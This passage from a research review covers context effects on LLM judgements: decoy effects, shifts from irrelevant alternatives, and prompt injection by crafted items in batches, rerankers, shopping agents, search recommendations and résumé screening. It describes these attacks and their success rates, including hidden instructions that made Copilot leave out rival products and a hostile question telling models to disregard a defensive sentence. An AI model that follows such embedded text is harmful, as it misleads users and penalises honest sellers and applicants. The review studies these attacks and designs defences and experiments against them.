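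Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthens human-like biases. Their decoy results support this less well than their results for two other biases do. Only three of the eight decoy scores for the tuned DaVinci, T5 and Mistral models are positive.

The negative scores don't show resistance to decoys either. DaVinci nearly always chose the last option listed. A model that always did this would choose the target half the time from two products and a third of the time from three, for a score of −0.17. Flan-T5 almost always chose the more expensive product even without a decoy, so a decoy could hardly make it choose that product more often. GPT-4's score of 0.38 is the clearest attraction effect in the experiment.

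In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as fair recruiters for six occupations, and averaged the results over all orders of the candidates. The nurses above come from their example prompt, which said that the two qualifications were equally important. The decoy made the target more likely to be hired in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4, where the effect was larger on average.

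The exception was GPT-4's choice of a mechanical engineer, where the researchers found no significant effect. But when they gave the decoy the same degree as the target, GPT-4 became significantly more likely to choose the target. A model that shows no effect with one decoy may therefore still be affected by another.

The third candidate was given every combination of qualifications to test how much the decoy's position mattered. A decoy that was worse than only one of the other two candidates generally helped that candidate, while a decoy that was worse than both had little effect. When both qualifications were measured in years, the effect was strongest for decoys that were worse than the favoured candidate on both. When one qualification was a degree, the effect was strongest for decoys with the same degree as the favoured candidate.

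GPT-4 also tended to favour a compromise. Adding a candidate with one year of one skill and eight of the other could help the target, whose three and six years then fell between those of the other two candidates. The added candidate is not a decoy, because it is better than both of the others on one skill.

The decoy's gender also made a difference, though it was irrelevant to the job. The descriptions indicated gender only through "his" or "her". With GPT-3.5, the decoy generally helped the target only if both had the same gender. GPT-4 showed no consistent difference across occupations. A detailed warning about decoys, with an example, did not significantly reduce the average effect in either model.

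These models are old, and each candidate had only two qualifications. Real CVs are harder to compare, and one candidate is rarely worse than another in every respect. However, Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an outdated CV left in a database could act as a decoy for the same person's current one.

### Decoys in medical information

Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, tested ratings instead of choices. Nine models and 540 people rated the credibility of web articles about three COVID-19 treatments on a scale of 1 to 5. For each search, the models received a misleading article, a correct one and a third that was either a decoy or a random article. The decoy was an obviously false article on the same subtopic as the misleading one.

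In one set-up, the model went through four searches in a row and could see its earlier ratings. GPT-4o rated the misleading articles higher with the decoy on all three topics, for example 3.51 instead of 3.02 on blood pressure drugs. The rows for two Claude 3 models in the paper's table repeat figures for Llama models. For the other seven models, ratings of the misleading articles rose significantly with the decoy in 12 of 21 model-topic combinations and fell significantly in three.

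The effect was much weaker when each search had its own prompt. No model rated the misleading articles significantly higher on more than one topic, and GPT-3.5 rated them lower on all three. The decoy had no significant effect on the human raters overall, though it did in some subgroups.

This is weaker evidence about preferences than the hiring study provides. The control group saw a random article in the decoy's place, and that article was often credible. A rise in ratings could therefore come from removing a credible article as well as from adding a false one, much like the contrast effects on scores described earlier. The models also rated the same few articles many times, so the small p-values are little evidence that the effect extends to other articles. The decoy narrowed the gap in ratings, but every model still gave the correct articles the highest average rating.

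### Swapping C for D

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had two Llama 3 models rank three responses to a prompt, then replaced the third response, C, with another, D, and had the models rank them again. They counted a reversal if A ranked above B in one ranking and below it in the other. A and B appeared in the same positions in both lists shown to the model. The table gives the percentage of samples with a reversal when the model judged the responses overall and when it judged only how well they followed instructions.

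| Model | C or D last: overall | C or D last: instructions | C or D first: overall | C or D first: instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.5 | 9.5 | 17.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.1 | 6.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 |

Reversals were more common when the replaced response came first, possibly because a response that comes before A and B can affect how the model processes them, while one that comes after can affect only how the model then compares them.

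C and D were ordinary responses, so these reversals did not require a decoy. But Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often A and B change places when the same list is rerun or reworded, so the share of reversals that D caused is unknown.

### A pre-registered test with a noise baseline

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju ran the most thorough test so far in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026). They tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before the first measurement, then made 299,463 calls.

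The tasks were to assign messages to banking or general intents, or news stories to topics. For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that Jev had found most likely in a preliminary run. The main measurements used the 647 texts for which A and B both had a probability of at least 0.05. The researchers compared the log-odds of A against B in a list of two with the log-odds after adding one of five options:

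- an unrelated label from another domain
- a random label from the same task
- the label most similar to A
- the label most similar to B
- a paraphrase of B.

They ran the two-option list in both orders and each three-option list in all six. For the main comparison, they kept the added option last and averaged over the two orders of A and B, which cancels any preference for the first slot.

Jev does not always return the same probabilities for the same request, so some shift would appear even if the added option had no effect. To remove this noise, the researchers ran both lists twice and calculated

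y = (ΔL)² − (n₃² + n₂²)/2,

where ΔL is the measured shift in log-odds, n₃ is the difference between the two runs of the three-option list, and n₂ is the same for the two-option list. To see why this works, suppose each measurement is a true value plus independent noise, with variance σ₃² for three options and σ₂² for two. The average of (ΔL)² is then the true shift squared plus σ₃² + σ₂². The difference between two runs contains noise twice, so n₃² averages 2σ₃² and n₂² averages 2σ₂². Half of their sum is exactly the excess. The square root of the average y is therefore an estimate of the typical true shift, whatever its direction.

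Every added option shifted the odds between the other two. On the two intent datasets, the typical shift was 0.20 to 0.23 nats for unrelated labels, 0.24 to 0.32 for similar ones and 0.43 to 0.52 for the paraphrase. Noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. Replacing the labels with neutral names and moving their text into the descriptions did not reduce the effect.

Adding an option reversed some preferences. Across all the banking messages, adding an unrelated, random or similar label changed Jev's top choice 5 to 6% of the time, compared with 1% for repeating the two-option request. Because the unrelated label received at most 0.1% of the probability, nearly all the changes it caused must have been reversals between A and B, or broken ties.

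On average, the results do not support the attraction effect. Adding a label similar to B shifted the odds by 0.10 nats towards A, so the added label took probability from the option it resembled. Adding a label similar to A had no clear average effect when that label came last. The added labels were not decoys in the strict sense, because the labels had no attributes on which one could be worse than another.

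### Nearly a copy

The paraphrase of B was used in place of an exact copy. For the 547 texts in the main copy test, the next table compares Jev's average probabilities with the two predictions.

| | A (correct) | B | Paraphrase of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.66 | 0.34 | – |
| Predicted by Luce's rule | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Predicted if the paraphrase fully substitutes for B | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
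| Measured | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

A kept nearly all of its probability, as it would if Jev treated the two versions of B as one option. The paraphrase received about a third of B's original probability, and the log-odds of A against B rose by 0.37 nats, about half of the 0.69 expected under full substitution. An exact copy might have split the probability more evenly, but Rajput and colleagues did not test one.

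In a related test, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used answers from closely related chatbots as near-copies and had four language models pick the best of three answers. An answer's log-odds against one rival fell by 0.10 nats (interval 0.05 to 0.16) when the other rival came from a sibling of the model that wrote the answer, rather than from an unrelated model of similar strength. Substitution again predicts this direction.

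However, this figure combines choices over many questions, and combined odds can shift even if every judgement obeys Luce's rule. Suppose the sibling models S1 and S2 both have strength 4 on one question and 1 on another. An outsider T has strengths 1 and 4, and an unrelated model U has strength 2 on both. Across the two questions, the chooser picks S1 and T 36% of the time each from the list S1, U, T. From S1, S2, T, it picks T 39% of the time and S1 31%, so T now leads even though the odds of picking S1 over T have not changed on either question. When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within questions, the average shift fell to 0.03 nats and was no longer distinguishable from zero, though it remained clear for two of the four judges.

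### Longer lists and separate questions

Rajput and colleagues also lengthened the list to 255 options, keeping A and B first. They added either unrelated labels or, until these ran out, other labels from the same task.

| Options in the list | Shift, unrelated labels (nats) | Shift, same-task labels (nats) | Accuracy, unrelated labels | Accuracy, same-task labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 85.2% | 85.5% |
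| 16 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 81.4% | 83.9% |

At 255 options, unrelated labels moved the odds against the correct answer by 0.31 nats on average. The shift grew steadily with each doubling of the list and did not level off. A shift of 1 nat multiplies or divides the odds by 2.7, which would change a probability of 0.70 to either 0.86 or 0.46.

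The proposed remedy was to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each option. This almost eliminated the effect, as adding options moved the ratio of two "yes" probabilities by no more than 0.02 nats. The questions could share one request because Jev's answers to them did not affect one another. But choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than giving Jev the whole list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% with separate questions and 84.9% with the whole list. Ties explain little of this gap.

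A comparison of Jev with two other small models suggests that seeing the whole list can help a model as well as disrupt its choices. Kev-4B scores each option on its own and then rescales the scores to sum to 1, so it follows Luce's rule almost exactly. On difficult texts with two options, it was slightly more accurate than Jev, at 74.7% against 72.9%. With 255 options, most of them unrelated, its accuracy fell to 57.8%, while Jev's fell only to 62.7%. But sensitivity to the list doesn't guarantee accuracy. A general language model that read all the options in its prompt shifted by 0.70 to 1.10 nats when one option was added, and it was the least accurate of the three.

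The main measurements covered only one product, Jev, and used deliberately difficult texts. A second test, on an open model called Laya, found the same kind of failure. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, added options one at a time while keeping the correct answer and one rival fixed. In both versions of Laya, the gap between the two grew in favour of the correct answer by 0.24 to 2.07 nats each time the list doubled, measured before the model's final rescaling.

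Laya also compared the correct answer with each rival separately. In 22 to 38% of the cases where Laya chose a wrong answer from the full list, the correct answer had won every one of these comparisons, so presenting the full list reversed at least one preference. The order of the list may explain many of these reversals, since reshuffling it changed 2 to 19% of Laya's choices.

### When is a change of preference reasonable?

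On a strict view, an added option should never change the relative preference between two others, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) gives the example of a legislator who divides attention between the Finance and Budget committees. The split between those two should be the same whether or not the Rules committee is under consideration, because Rules has no bearing on it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) lists this condition among six for treating a model's probabilities as evidence of its preferences. If the balance between A and B depends on C, one list cannot establish whether the model generally prefers A or B.

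The opposing answer is that an option nobody would choose can still provide evidence about the other options. In 1957, Luce himself and Howard Raiffa described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon instead of steak, then switches to steak after learning that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. The diner wants neither new dish, but they suggest that the cook can be trusted with a steak. This changes the diner's beliefs about the steak without changing the diner's tastes.

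An added label can change what another label means, much as one of the sea otter passages supplied a fact that made another relevant. Suppose a bank sorts messages under "lost card" or "card not working", and a customer writes that a thief took the card. "Lost card" is the better of the two. If the bank adds "stolen card", the new label fits better and also narrows what "lost card" means. A model could then reasonably become less confident in "lost card" relative to "card not working".

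In the nurse example, by contrast, a reversal is an error. The prompt states each candidate's experience and gives the two skills equal weight, so adding a third nurse with less experience provides no information about the first two. The recruiter's task was to choose the most qualified candidate, and a skill's rarity, which the other applicants may indicate, does not make anyone more qualified. The decoy's gender is even less informative.

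Duplicate options are the best argument against treating Luce's rule as a standard of good judgement. Listing a label twice is no reason to halve its rival's odds against the pair, so a sensible chooser should break the rule. But a program that then picks the single most likely option can still be wrong. If the correct label is listed twice, its probability is split between the copies, and a less likely rival can win. The duplicate in the list causes this error, and removing it or adding the two probabilities together corrects it.

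The measurements on Jev suggest that both answers are partly right. Jev chose more accurately when it saw the options together than when it answered separate questions, which would be surprising if the other options carried no useful information. But most of the shifts from a single added option do not seem to reflect new information about the right label. Even an unrelated news topic moved the odds by more than the noise, and accuracy with one added option stayed between 85.3 and 86.1%, compared with 85.5% without it. Accuracy should have improved more if the shifts had mostly come from such information.

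Laya's shifts favoured the correct answer, but that alone does not make them reasonable. A model that simply raised the probability of whichever option was already ahead would also favour the correct answer on average, because the correct answer is usually ahead. Justifying a particular reversal requires saying what the added option reveals about A, B or the task. Even reasonable shifts make probabilities from different lists hard to compare, and Rajput and colleagues advise developers to reset their thresholds whenever the list of options changes.

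## Can one crafted item skew how the others are judged?

In the experiments so far, chance or a researcher decided which items shared a prompt. In practice, the people who write the items often have a stake in the result. Sellers want the model to recommend their product, applicants want an interview and students want a good grade. Some of them tailor their text to the model, which reads it in the same stream of tokens as the developer's instructions. Security researchers use the term *prompt injection* when an item contains text that the model may follow as an instruction. A crafted item can also influence the model without an instruction, through a claim, a date or a line of praise.

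A crafted item can have three effects. *Self-promotion* raises the item's own grade or rank. A *changed standard* alters how the model judges every item, for example by making it reward length instead of accuracy. *Direct interference* alters what the model writes about the other items, regardless of their quality. Suppose a model grades five essays, A to E, from 0 to 10, and the writer of E has added crafted text to it.

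| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crafted text | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Self-promotion | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Changed standard: length counts | 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Direct interference: all others get 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With self-promotion, A to D each drop one rank, but only because E displaces them, and their grades stay the same. The three effects can't be told apart from E's grade alone, which is 9 under both self-promotion and a changed standard, and under direct interference is the same as with no crafted text. An experiment also has to record results for A to D, but most experiments on crafted items record only E's.

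### One hostile question in a batch

*Efficient but Vulnerable* (Yue and Yao, 2025) provides the best evidence of direct interference. Yue and Yao imagined a service that puts several users' questions into one prompt to save money, and tested what happens when one user adds an instruction aimed at everyone's answers. They grouped 200 maths word problems and 200 reading questions into 80 batches of five. They then paired each batch with each of 100 hostile instructions, attaching the instruction to a randomly chosen question, which produced 8,000 test batches.

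Half of the instructions were to add content to every answer, such as an advertisement or a link. The other half interfered with the reasoning or the final result. GPT-4o used a separate test for each instruction to check whether each answer followed it. The success rate is the share that did.

| Model | Average success rate | Maths accuracy, no attack | Maths accuracy, attack on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
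| DeepSeek-R1 (100 batches only) | 96.8% | 96.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.2% | 90.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 92.0% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.8% | 88.2% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 96.2% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.0% | 78.4% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8% | 85.0% | 27.1% |

The accuracy figures confirm that the damage spread to the other questions. The hostile instruction was in only one of the five questions, so spoiling that answer alone could have lowered accuracy by at most 20 points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 67 points, so at least 47 points of the drop came from the unaltered questions.

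The hostile question usually did the most harm in the first slot, and it generally did more harm in the last slot than in the middle. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate differed by up to 27 points between the start and the middle.

Larger batches gave little protection. When Yue and Yao doubled the batch size to ten, the success rate fell by less than five percentage points for every model, so one hostile question affected about twice as many people. At GPT-4o's rates, it would alter 3.7 of the four other answers in a batch of five and 8.3 of the nine others in a batch of ten.

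Six of the models were much better at refusing to write hate speech than at stopping an instruction in one question from affecting their answers to the others. When the hostile instruction asked for hate speech in every answer, its success rate fell to between 10 and 31% for these six, but it stayed at 95% for DeepSeek-R1. No model flagged the ordinary attacks as unsafe, even when it didn't follow them.

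Yue and Yao also added a sentence telling the model to treat every question independently. This cut GPT-4o's rate from 92.5% to 46.2%, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 62.8% to 57.6%. When the hostile question told the model to disregard that sentence, GPT-4o's rate rose again to 80.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 69.8% to 0.7% with the sentence, and was still only 1.7% when the hostile question tried to cancel it. It could therefore keep questions apart when the developer asked, though it often failed to without the sentence.

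All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and these rates should not be read as estimates for current ones.

### How the instruction reaches the other answers

Yue and Yao looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.2-3B. A language model contains many *attention heads*, components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on as it processes each new one. The researchers ran pairs of contrasting prompts, copied one head's activity from one run into the other, and measured how much the output changed. If replacing a head's activity changes whether the model follows the hostile instruction, that head helps cause the effect.

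A few heads had a strong effect of this kind across instructions and datasets, and they attended mostly to the hostile instruction. Yue and Yao call them interference heads. The analysis covered only a small set of instructions and batches. Yue and Yao did not establish whether the model also needs these heads for its normal work, in which case switching them off would make its answers worse. They also did not test whether ordinary neighbours influence answers through these heads.

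The model's internal state also reveals the attack before the model has written an answer. Yue and Yao trained a simple linear classifier on the last layer's activity at the end of the prompt, to tell attacked batches from clean ones. It was right 98% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B and 94% for Qwen2.5-7B when the attacks used instructions from its training data. With new instructions, the averages were 93 and 92%. (The Llama average is less certain, because the detailed figures printed for it repeat a row for Qwen.)

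If both kinds of error are equally common, a detector that is right 93% of the time flags 7% of clean batches. Hostile batches may be far rarer than that, in which case most alarms would be false. These false alarms would do only modest harm. Yue and Yao suggest that a service could process each question in a flagged batch separately, so it would lose the savings from batching on about one batch in fourteen. A harder test would include harmless items that contain instructions, such as a student's essay about how to write prompts. The detector learned to recognise instructions, so there is little reason to expect it to catch a false claim or date.

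### Keeping rivals out of a recommendation

Instructions hidden in one candidate's text can also skew recommendations. In early 2024, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr created web pages for invented cameras and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to recommend a camera (*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2024). With two ordinary pages, Copilot always recommended both cameras. After they added hidden instructions to one page, it recommended that camera about 2.5 times as often as the other.

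The rival probably lost because Copilot followed an instruction to leave out other products. An example page in the paper contains such an instruction. The loss was not a side effect of promotion, and displacement cannot explain it either, because Copilot was free to recommend both products.

The crafted text could even be on a page unrelated to the product. In another test, text on one page promoted an invented newspaper and was meant to suppress all other news sources. Copilot cited only that newspaper in at most 25% of runs. The comparable figure was at least 95% in a related test where the text was on a product's own page. The attack worked best when the crafted page came last in the search results, whereas Yue and Yao's hostile questions worked best in the first slot. In 80% of the successful runs, the answer did not mention the crafted page.

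When more than one of four competing products used such instructions, Claude 3 Opus often recommended nothing, so an honest seller could lose a recommendation without any rival gaining it. These search products have since changed, and Microsoft told the researchers that it was adding protections.

### Replacing the task or the standard

Rerankers have a similar problem, and researchers have tested them on far more cases. In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) first had models choose or rank web passages. They then added crafted text to a passage that had not come first and ran the same comparison again. The added text either replaced the task of judging relevance with a different task or redefined what counts as relevant. They counted the attack as successful if the altered passage now came first.

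Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated the experiment in February 2026 and extended it to more models. Each result comes from up to 4,096 cases, with four passages per prompt in the setwise and listwise formats. The table gives success rates from their main test, in per cent.

| Model | Pairwise: new task | Pairwise: new standard | Setwise: new task | Setwise: new standard | Listwise: new standard |
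|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 | 8.0 | 87.2 | 83.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9 | 95.4 | 90.0 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1 | 71.0 | 94.9 | 90.5 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

In the pairwise and setwise formats, these rates differed from the original rates by less than six percentage points on average. The differences were larger for small models. For Qwen3-8B in the setwise format, for example, a new standard succeeded in 61.7% of cases in the original study and 83.8% in the repeat. The table omits the listwise results for a new task because the original prompt contained an error. Yin and colleagues corrected the prompt but left that combination out of their later comparisons.

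Qian and colleagues concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable, presumably because they follow instructions better. The repeat supports this only as a general tendency, since the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was diverted by the new task in 99.9% of pairwise comparisons, more often than any larger Qwen3 model.

Architecture made a bigger difference. The attacks succeeded only about 3% of the time on the two versions of Flan-T5, an older encoder-decoder model in which one part reads the entire input in both directions before another part writes the output. That average excludes the listwise format, where Flan-T5 could not produce a valid ranking even without an attack. Yin and colleagues suggest two reasons, though the comparison cannot separate their effects. Reading in both directions may make the model less likely to favour instructions near the end of the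 prompt, and its early training, in which it filled in missing stretches of text, may help it detect text that does not belong.

Both studies measured only the promoted passage. A pairwise prompt contains just one other passage, so it can't show whether the promoted passage changes how the others are ranked relative to each other. In the setwise format, the model names only the winner. A listwise ranking does include the order of the three untouched passages, but the success rate doesn't measure it.

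The results therefore do not establish that a new standard changed how the models judged the other passages, although the attack's name, *decision criteria hijacking*, might suggest this. Suppose the crafted text makes the model favour a feature that only the crafted passage has. A model that fully adopts this standard has no basis for reordering the other passages, so the crafted passage only displaces them. Every passage has a length and a date, so text that made the model favour long or recent passages could reorder the whole list, but the success rate would be the same in both cases.

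*SCI-Defense* (2026), which proposes a way to detect persuasive product listings, also defines an attack's success only by whether the promoted listing enters the top few places.

### How far displacement alone can lower quality

Yin and colleagues also measured how crafted text affects the quality of a whole ranking. They took the top 100 documents from a retriever and had models rerank them with the setwise method. They added crafted text to every document that people had judged irrelevant and left the relevant ones unchanged. For Llama-3.3-70B, nDCG@10 fell from 0.729 to between 0.074 and 0.297, depending on the text and its placement. Flan-T5-XL's score stayed close to its original 0.695.

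These figures come from tests with many crafted documents. If enough of those documents reach the top ten, few places remain for relevant ones, and nDCG@10 falls sharply even if the model keeps the relevant documents in the same order relative to one another.

A single crafted document can also lower nDCG@10 without any spillover. Suppose a query has at least ten equally relevant documents and the model puts ten of them in the top ten places. The credits for those places add up to 4.54, and nDCG@10 is 1. If an irrelevant document moves into first place, nine relevant documents remain in places 2 to 10. Their credits add up to 3.54, so nDCG@10 falls to 3.54/4.54, or 0.78. A drop of this size is therefore not evidence that the model judged the other documents differently.

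### False dates

Search engines often favour recently updated pages, and website owners can exploit this by changing a page's date without changing its content. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same tactic works on seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

Each model first reranked 100 passages for a query. Fang and colleagues then added an invented publication date to every passage. The passage in last place got 1 January 2025, and each place above it got a date one year earlier, back to 1926 for the passage in first place. The model then reranked the dated list.

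Individual passages moved by up to 95 places, and the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average. One year corresponds to one place in the first ranking, so a shift of 4.8 years means the new top ten had previously ranked 4.8 places lower on average. Llama-3-8B had the largest shift, and GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B were among the steadiest.

This measure probably overstates the effect of the dates. The top ten passages began with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that moved up into the top ten made that group newer, whatever the reason for the move. Reranking a list in a new starting order can move passages even without dates. A second run on the undated list would show how much of the shift comes from reranking alone.

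A pairwise test gives cleaner evidence. Fang and colleagues asked the model to choose between two passages that people had judged equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, kept them in the same order and asked again. The choice reversed in up to 25% of cases on average. Adding any text at all may have caused some of these reversals, and putting the same date on both passages would test for that.

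Unlike most work on crafted items, the experiment recorded the whole list, but it cannot isolate one item's influence because all 100 passages carried false dates. A single dated passage might only raise its own rank. It might also lead the model to start considering age for every passage, including those whose text hints at when they were written, without being instructed to.

### The price of a sales claim

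A shopping agent, a model that chooses products for a customer, reads text that sellers control. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how strongly one sentence in a product description can sway an agent's choice. They showed models two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, added a sales claim to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the claim's *price-equivalent*.

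For example, suppose a model chooses the product with the claim 60% of the time when it costs 12% more than its rival, and 30% of the time when it costs 18% more. Linear interpolation puts the price-equivalent at 14%, the premium at which the model would choose that product half the time. The researchers put the claim on each product equally often and showed the product with the claim first in half of the trials, so that neither the product nor its position could explain the result.

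The next table gives the price-equivalents of several claims for headphones. It includes Jev, the commercial model that Rajput and colleagues tested.

| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| Top seller with over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
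| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Neutral sentence | 2.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

Sentences that work about equally well at equal prices can differ in how large a price premium they offset. At equal prices, GPT-4o always chose the headphones with the 10,000-customer claim and almost always chose those with the neutral sentence. But it stopped choosing the headphones with the neutral sentence at a premium of about 2%, and those with the sales claim only at 13%. A claim can also make a product less likely to be chosen. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet chose the product described as having few left in stock only 19% of the time.

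The figures combine the effect of a claim with the model's sensitivity to price, so a low value for Claude Sonnet does not by itself mean that the claim had little effect on its choices. They also come from only six pairs of headphones. A high value does not prove that a model is irrational, because an expert recommendation would be useful information if it were true. GPT-4o's choices depended partly on whether the claim was relevant to the product. Praise from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, while a suitable expert recommendation was worth 21.6%.

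In each of the 113,472 trials, the model had to choose between two products, so any sale gained by the product with the claim was lost by the other. Without a third product, the trials could not show whether the claim changed how the other products compared with each other.

### Claims and praise in longer lists

Newer evidence from longer lists suggests that plain claims can work better than instructions. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and tours. They gave the models saved web pages in a fixed order and edited only one page, to promote one business. That business never came first in 160 runs with the original pages. It came first in 62 of 124 trials that each allowed up to 20 attempts at editing the page. The successful edits, rerun in new sessions, put the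 business first 94% of the time with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet.

The researchers scored each rise in rank on a scale where 1 is the largest possible rise. In a page's visible text, claims about the business averaged 0.96 and instructions to the model averaged 0.21. For Sonnet 5, the newer model, claims averaged 0.92 and instructions 0.04. Some current models may therefore be less affected by hostile instructions than those in Yue and Yao's benchmark, at least in recommendations, but still be influenced by a page's claims about its business. The study covered only four queries and recorded only the promoted business's rank.

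Job applicants have a similar incentive. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten applicants with equal experience. One sentence of praise that added no qualification raised an applicant by 4.2 places on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.6 places on GPT-4o-mini. An applicant who starts at a random place among ten can rise by at most 4.5 places on average, so DeepSeek put the praised applicant at or near the top almost every time. Because one applicant's rise in a ranking must push others down, the other nine each dropped by an average of 0.46 places on DeepSeek.

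Differences in experience gave some protection against praise but little against instructions. When half of the ten applicants had ten years' experience and the other half had five, praise raised one of the less experienced applicants by 3.0 places in DeepSeek's ranking, while an explicit instruction raised the applicant by 6.5. The largest possible average rise was seven places if the less experienced applicants normally filled the bottom five.

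The advantage faded as more applicants used the same text, and on DeepSeek it had almost disappeared once 80% of them did. Applicants who do not use the text lose out, but the fixed number of places is enough to explain this. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes the same pressure on brands, which received no recommendations if they left their text alone while their rivals optimised theirs. Baxi and colleagues state that they did not model spillover to the other applicants.

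### From changed answers to changed grades

Yue and Yao showed that one item can change the answers to other questions in its batch. A grade is a short final answer, much like the maths results that the hostile instructions altered, so in batch grading one student's answer could plausibly change the grades of a whole class. But grading prompts usually allow only a few possible outputs, and the benchmark did not include such prompts, so it gives no success rate for grades.

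There is less reason to think that an item that promotes itself will change the other items' scores. An answer that merely seems excellent could lower its neighbours' scores through contrast or raise them through anchoring, so we can only guess at the direction. Chen and colleagues' experiment mostly found contrast, but strong passages made up at least a third of the batch, so the result may not apply to one crafted item among 25.

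A change in the relative order of the other items is even harder to infer, because the crafted item would have to affect some of them more than others. It could do so by changing the standard the model applies, or by serving as a decoy for another product from the same seller, but the studies of crafted text did not test for either.

Some of the evidence may already exist. Qian and colleagues and Yin and colleagues collected listwise rankings that include the order of three untouched passages with and without the crafted text. But Xie and Alanwar found that ordinary neighbouring candidates alone change many verdicts, so the crafted text would have to reverse more preferences than an ordinary replacement in the same slot does.

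## Which experiment would show that one item has skewed the rest?

To find out whether a crafted item changes the other verdicts, a researcher can compare prompts that differ only in that item. Suppose a batch has five slots. Four of them hold ordinary items that never change or move. The fifth, the *test slot*, holds one of four things in turn:

- an ordinary item from the same collection
- the crafted item
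- a harmless *twin* of the crafted item, matched in length and quality
- nothing.

The model grades the items in each version of the prompt, and the researcher compares the four unchanged items' grades across versions. We call this design *single-slot replacement*.

### Why each control is needed

A crafted item usually differs from an ordinary one in length, topic and quality as well as in its crafted text, and any of these could affect the neighbours. Using the twin for comparison removes most of these differences. If a student's answer ends with an instruction to give every other answer a low grade, its twin could end with an equally long remark about the lesson. Someone should check the match independently. Rajput and colleagues ran a similar check on their paraphrased labels and left 69 of 2,500 out of the main copy test because a text-similarity model placed them closer to the rival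 label than to the original.

If the crafted text also raises its own item's grade from 5 to 9, the neighbours' grades might fall simply because the batch contains a 9. Another twin that gets a 9 on merit, without crafted text, would test this. If the neighbours' grades fall just as much beside that twin, ordinary contrast can explain the result.

The ordinary item gives a sense of scale, because it shows how far any change of neighbour would move the verdicts.

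The main comparison should be between the crafted item and its twin. The empty slot shows the effect of having any fifth item at all, but it is a poor main baseline. Deleting the item moves every later item up one slot. Replacing it with a dash keeps the slots the same, but the model may react to the dash. When Xie and Alanwar replaced the texts of all 24 neighbours with dashes and kept the earlier verdicts, 12 to 41% of decisions changed, though one dash would presumably change fewer.

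The researcher then repeats the whole set with the test slot in each position, because hostile text worked best in the first slot in one of the attack studies and in the last slot in another. Each position needs its own twin prompt so that the neighbours occupy the same slots within each comparison.

Rotation also gives some evidence about how the crafted item influences the others. In batch grading, the item's own verdict can affect only the verdicts written after it, so any effect on earlier verdicts must come from the item's text.

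Grading every item alone also shows whether the crafted text raises its item's grade without any neighbours, and whether the untouched items move towards or away from the grades they get alone. But those grades are not ground truth. Xie and Alanwar graded the same items in fifteen random batches and adjusted the cut-off so that batches passed as many items as single-item grading did. The single-item decision differed from the majority of thirteen batches on 10.4% of items, and the decision from one batch differed from the majority of thirteen others on 11.0%, so single-item grading agreed with the majority about as often as one batch did.

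### Direct and spillover effects

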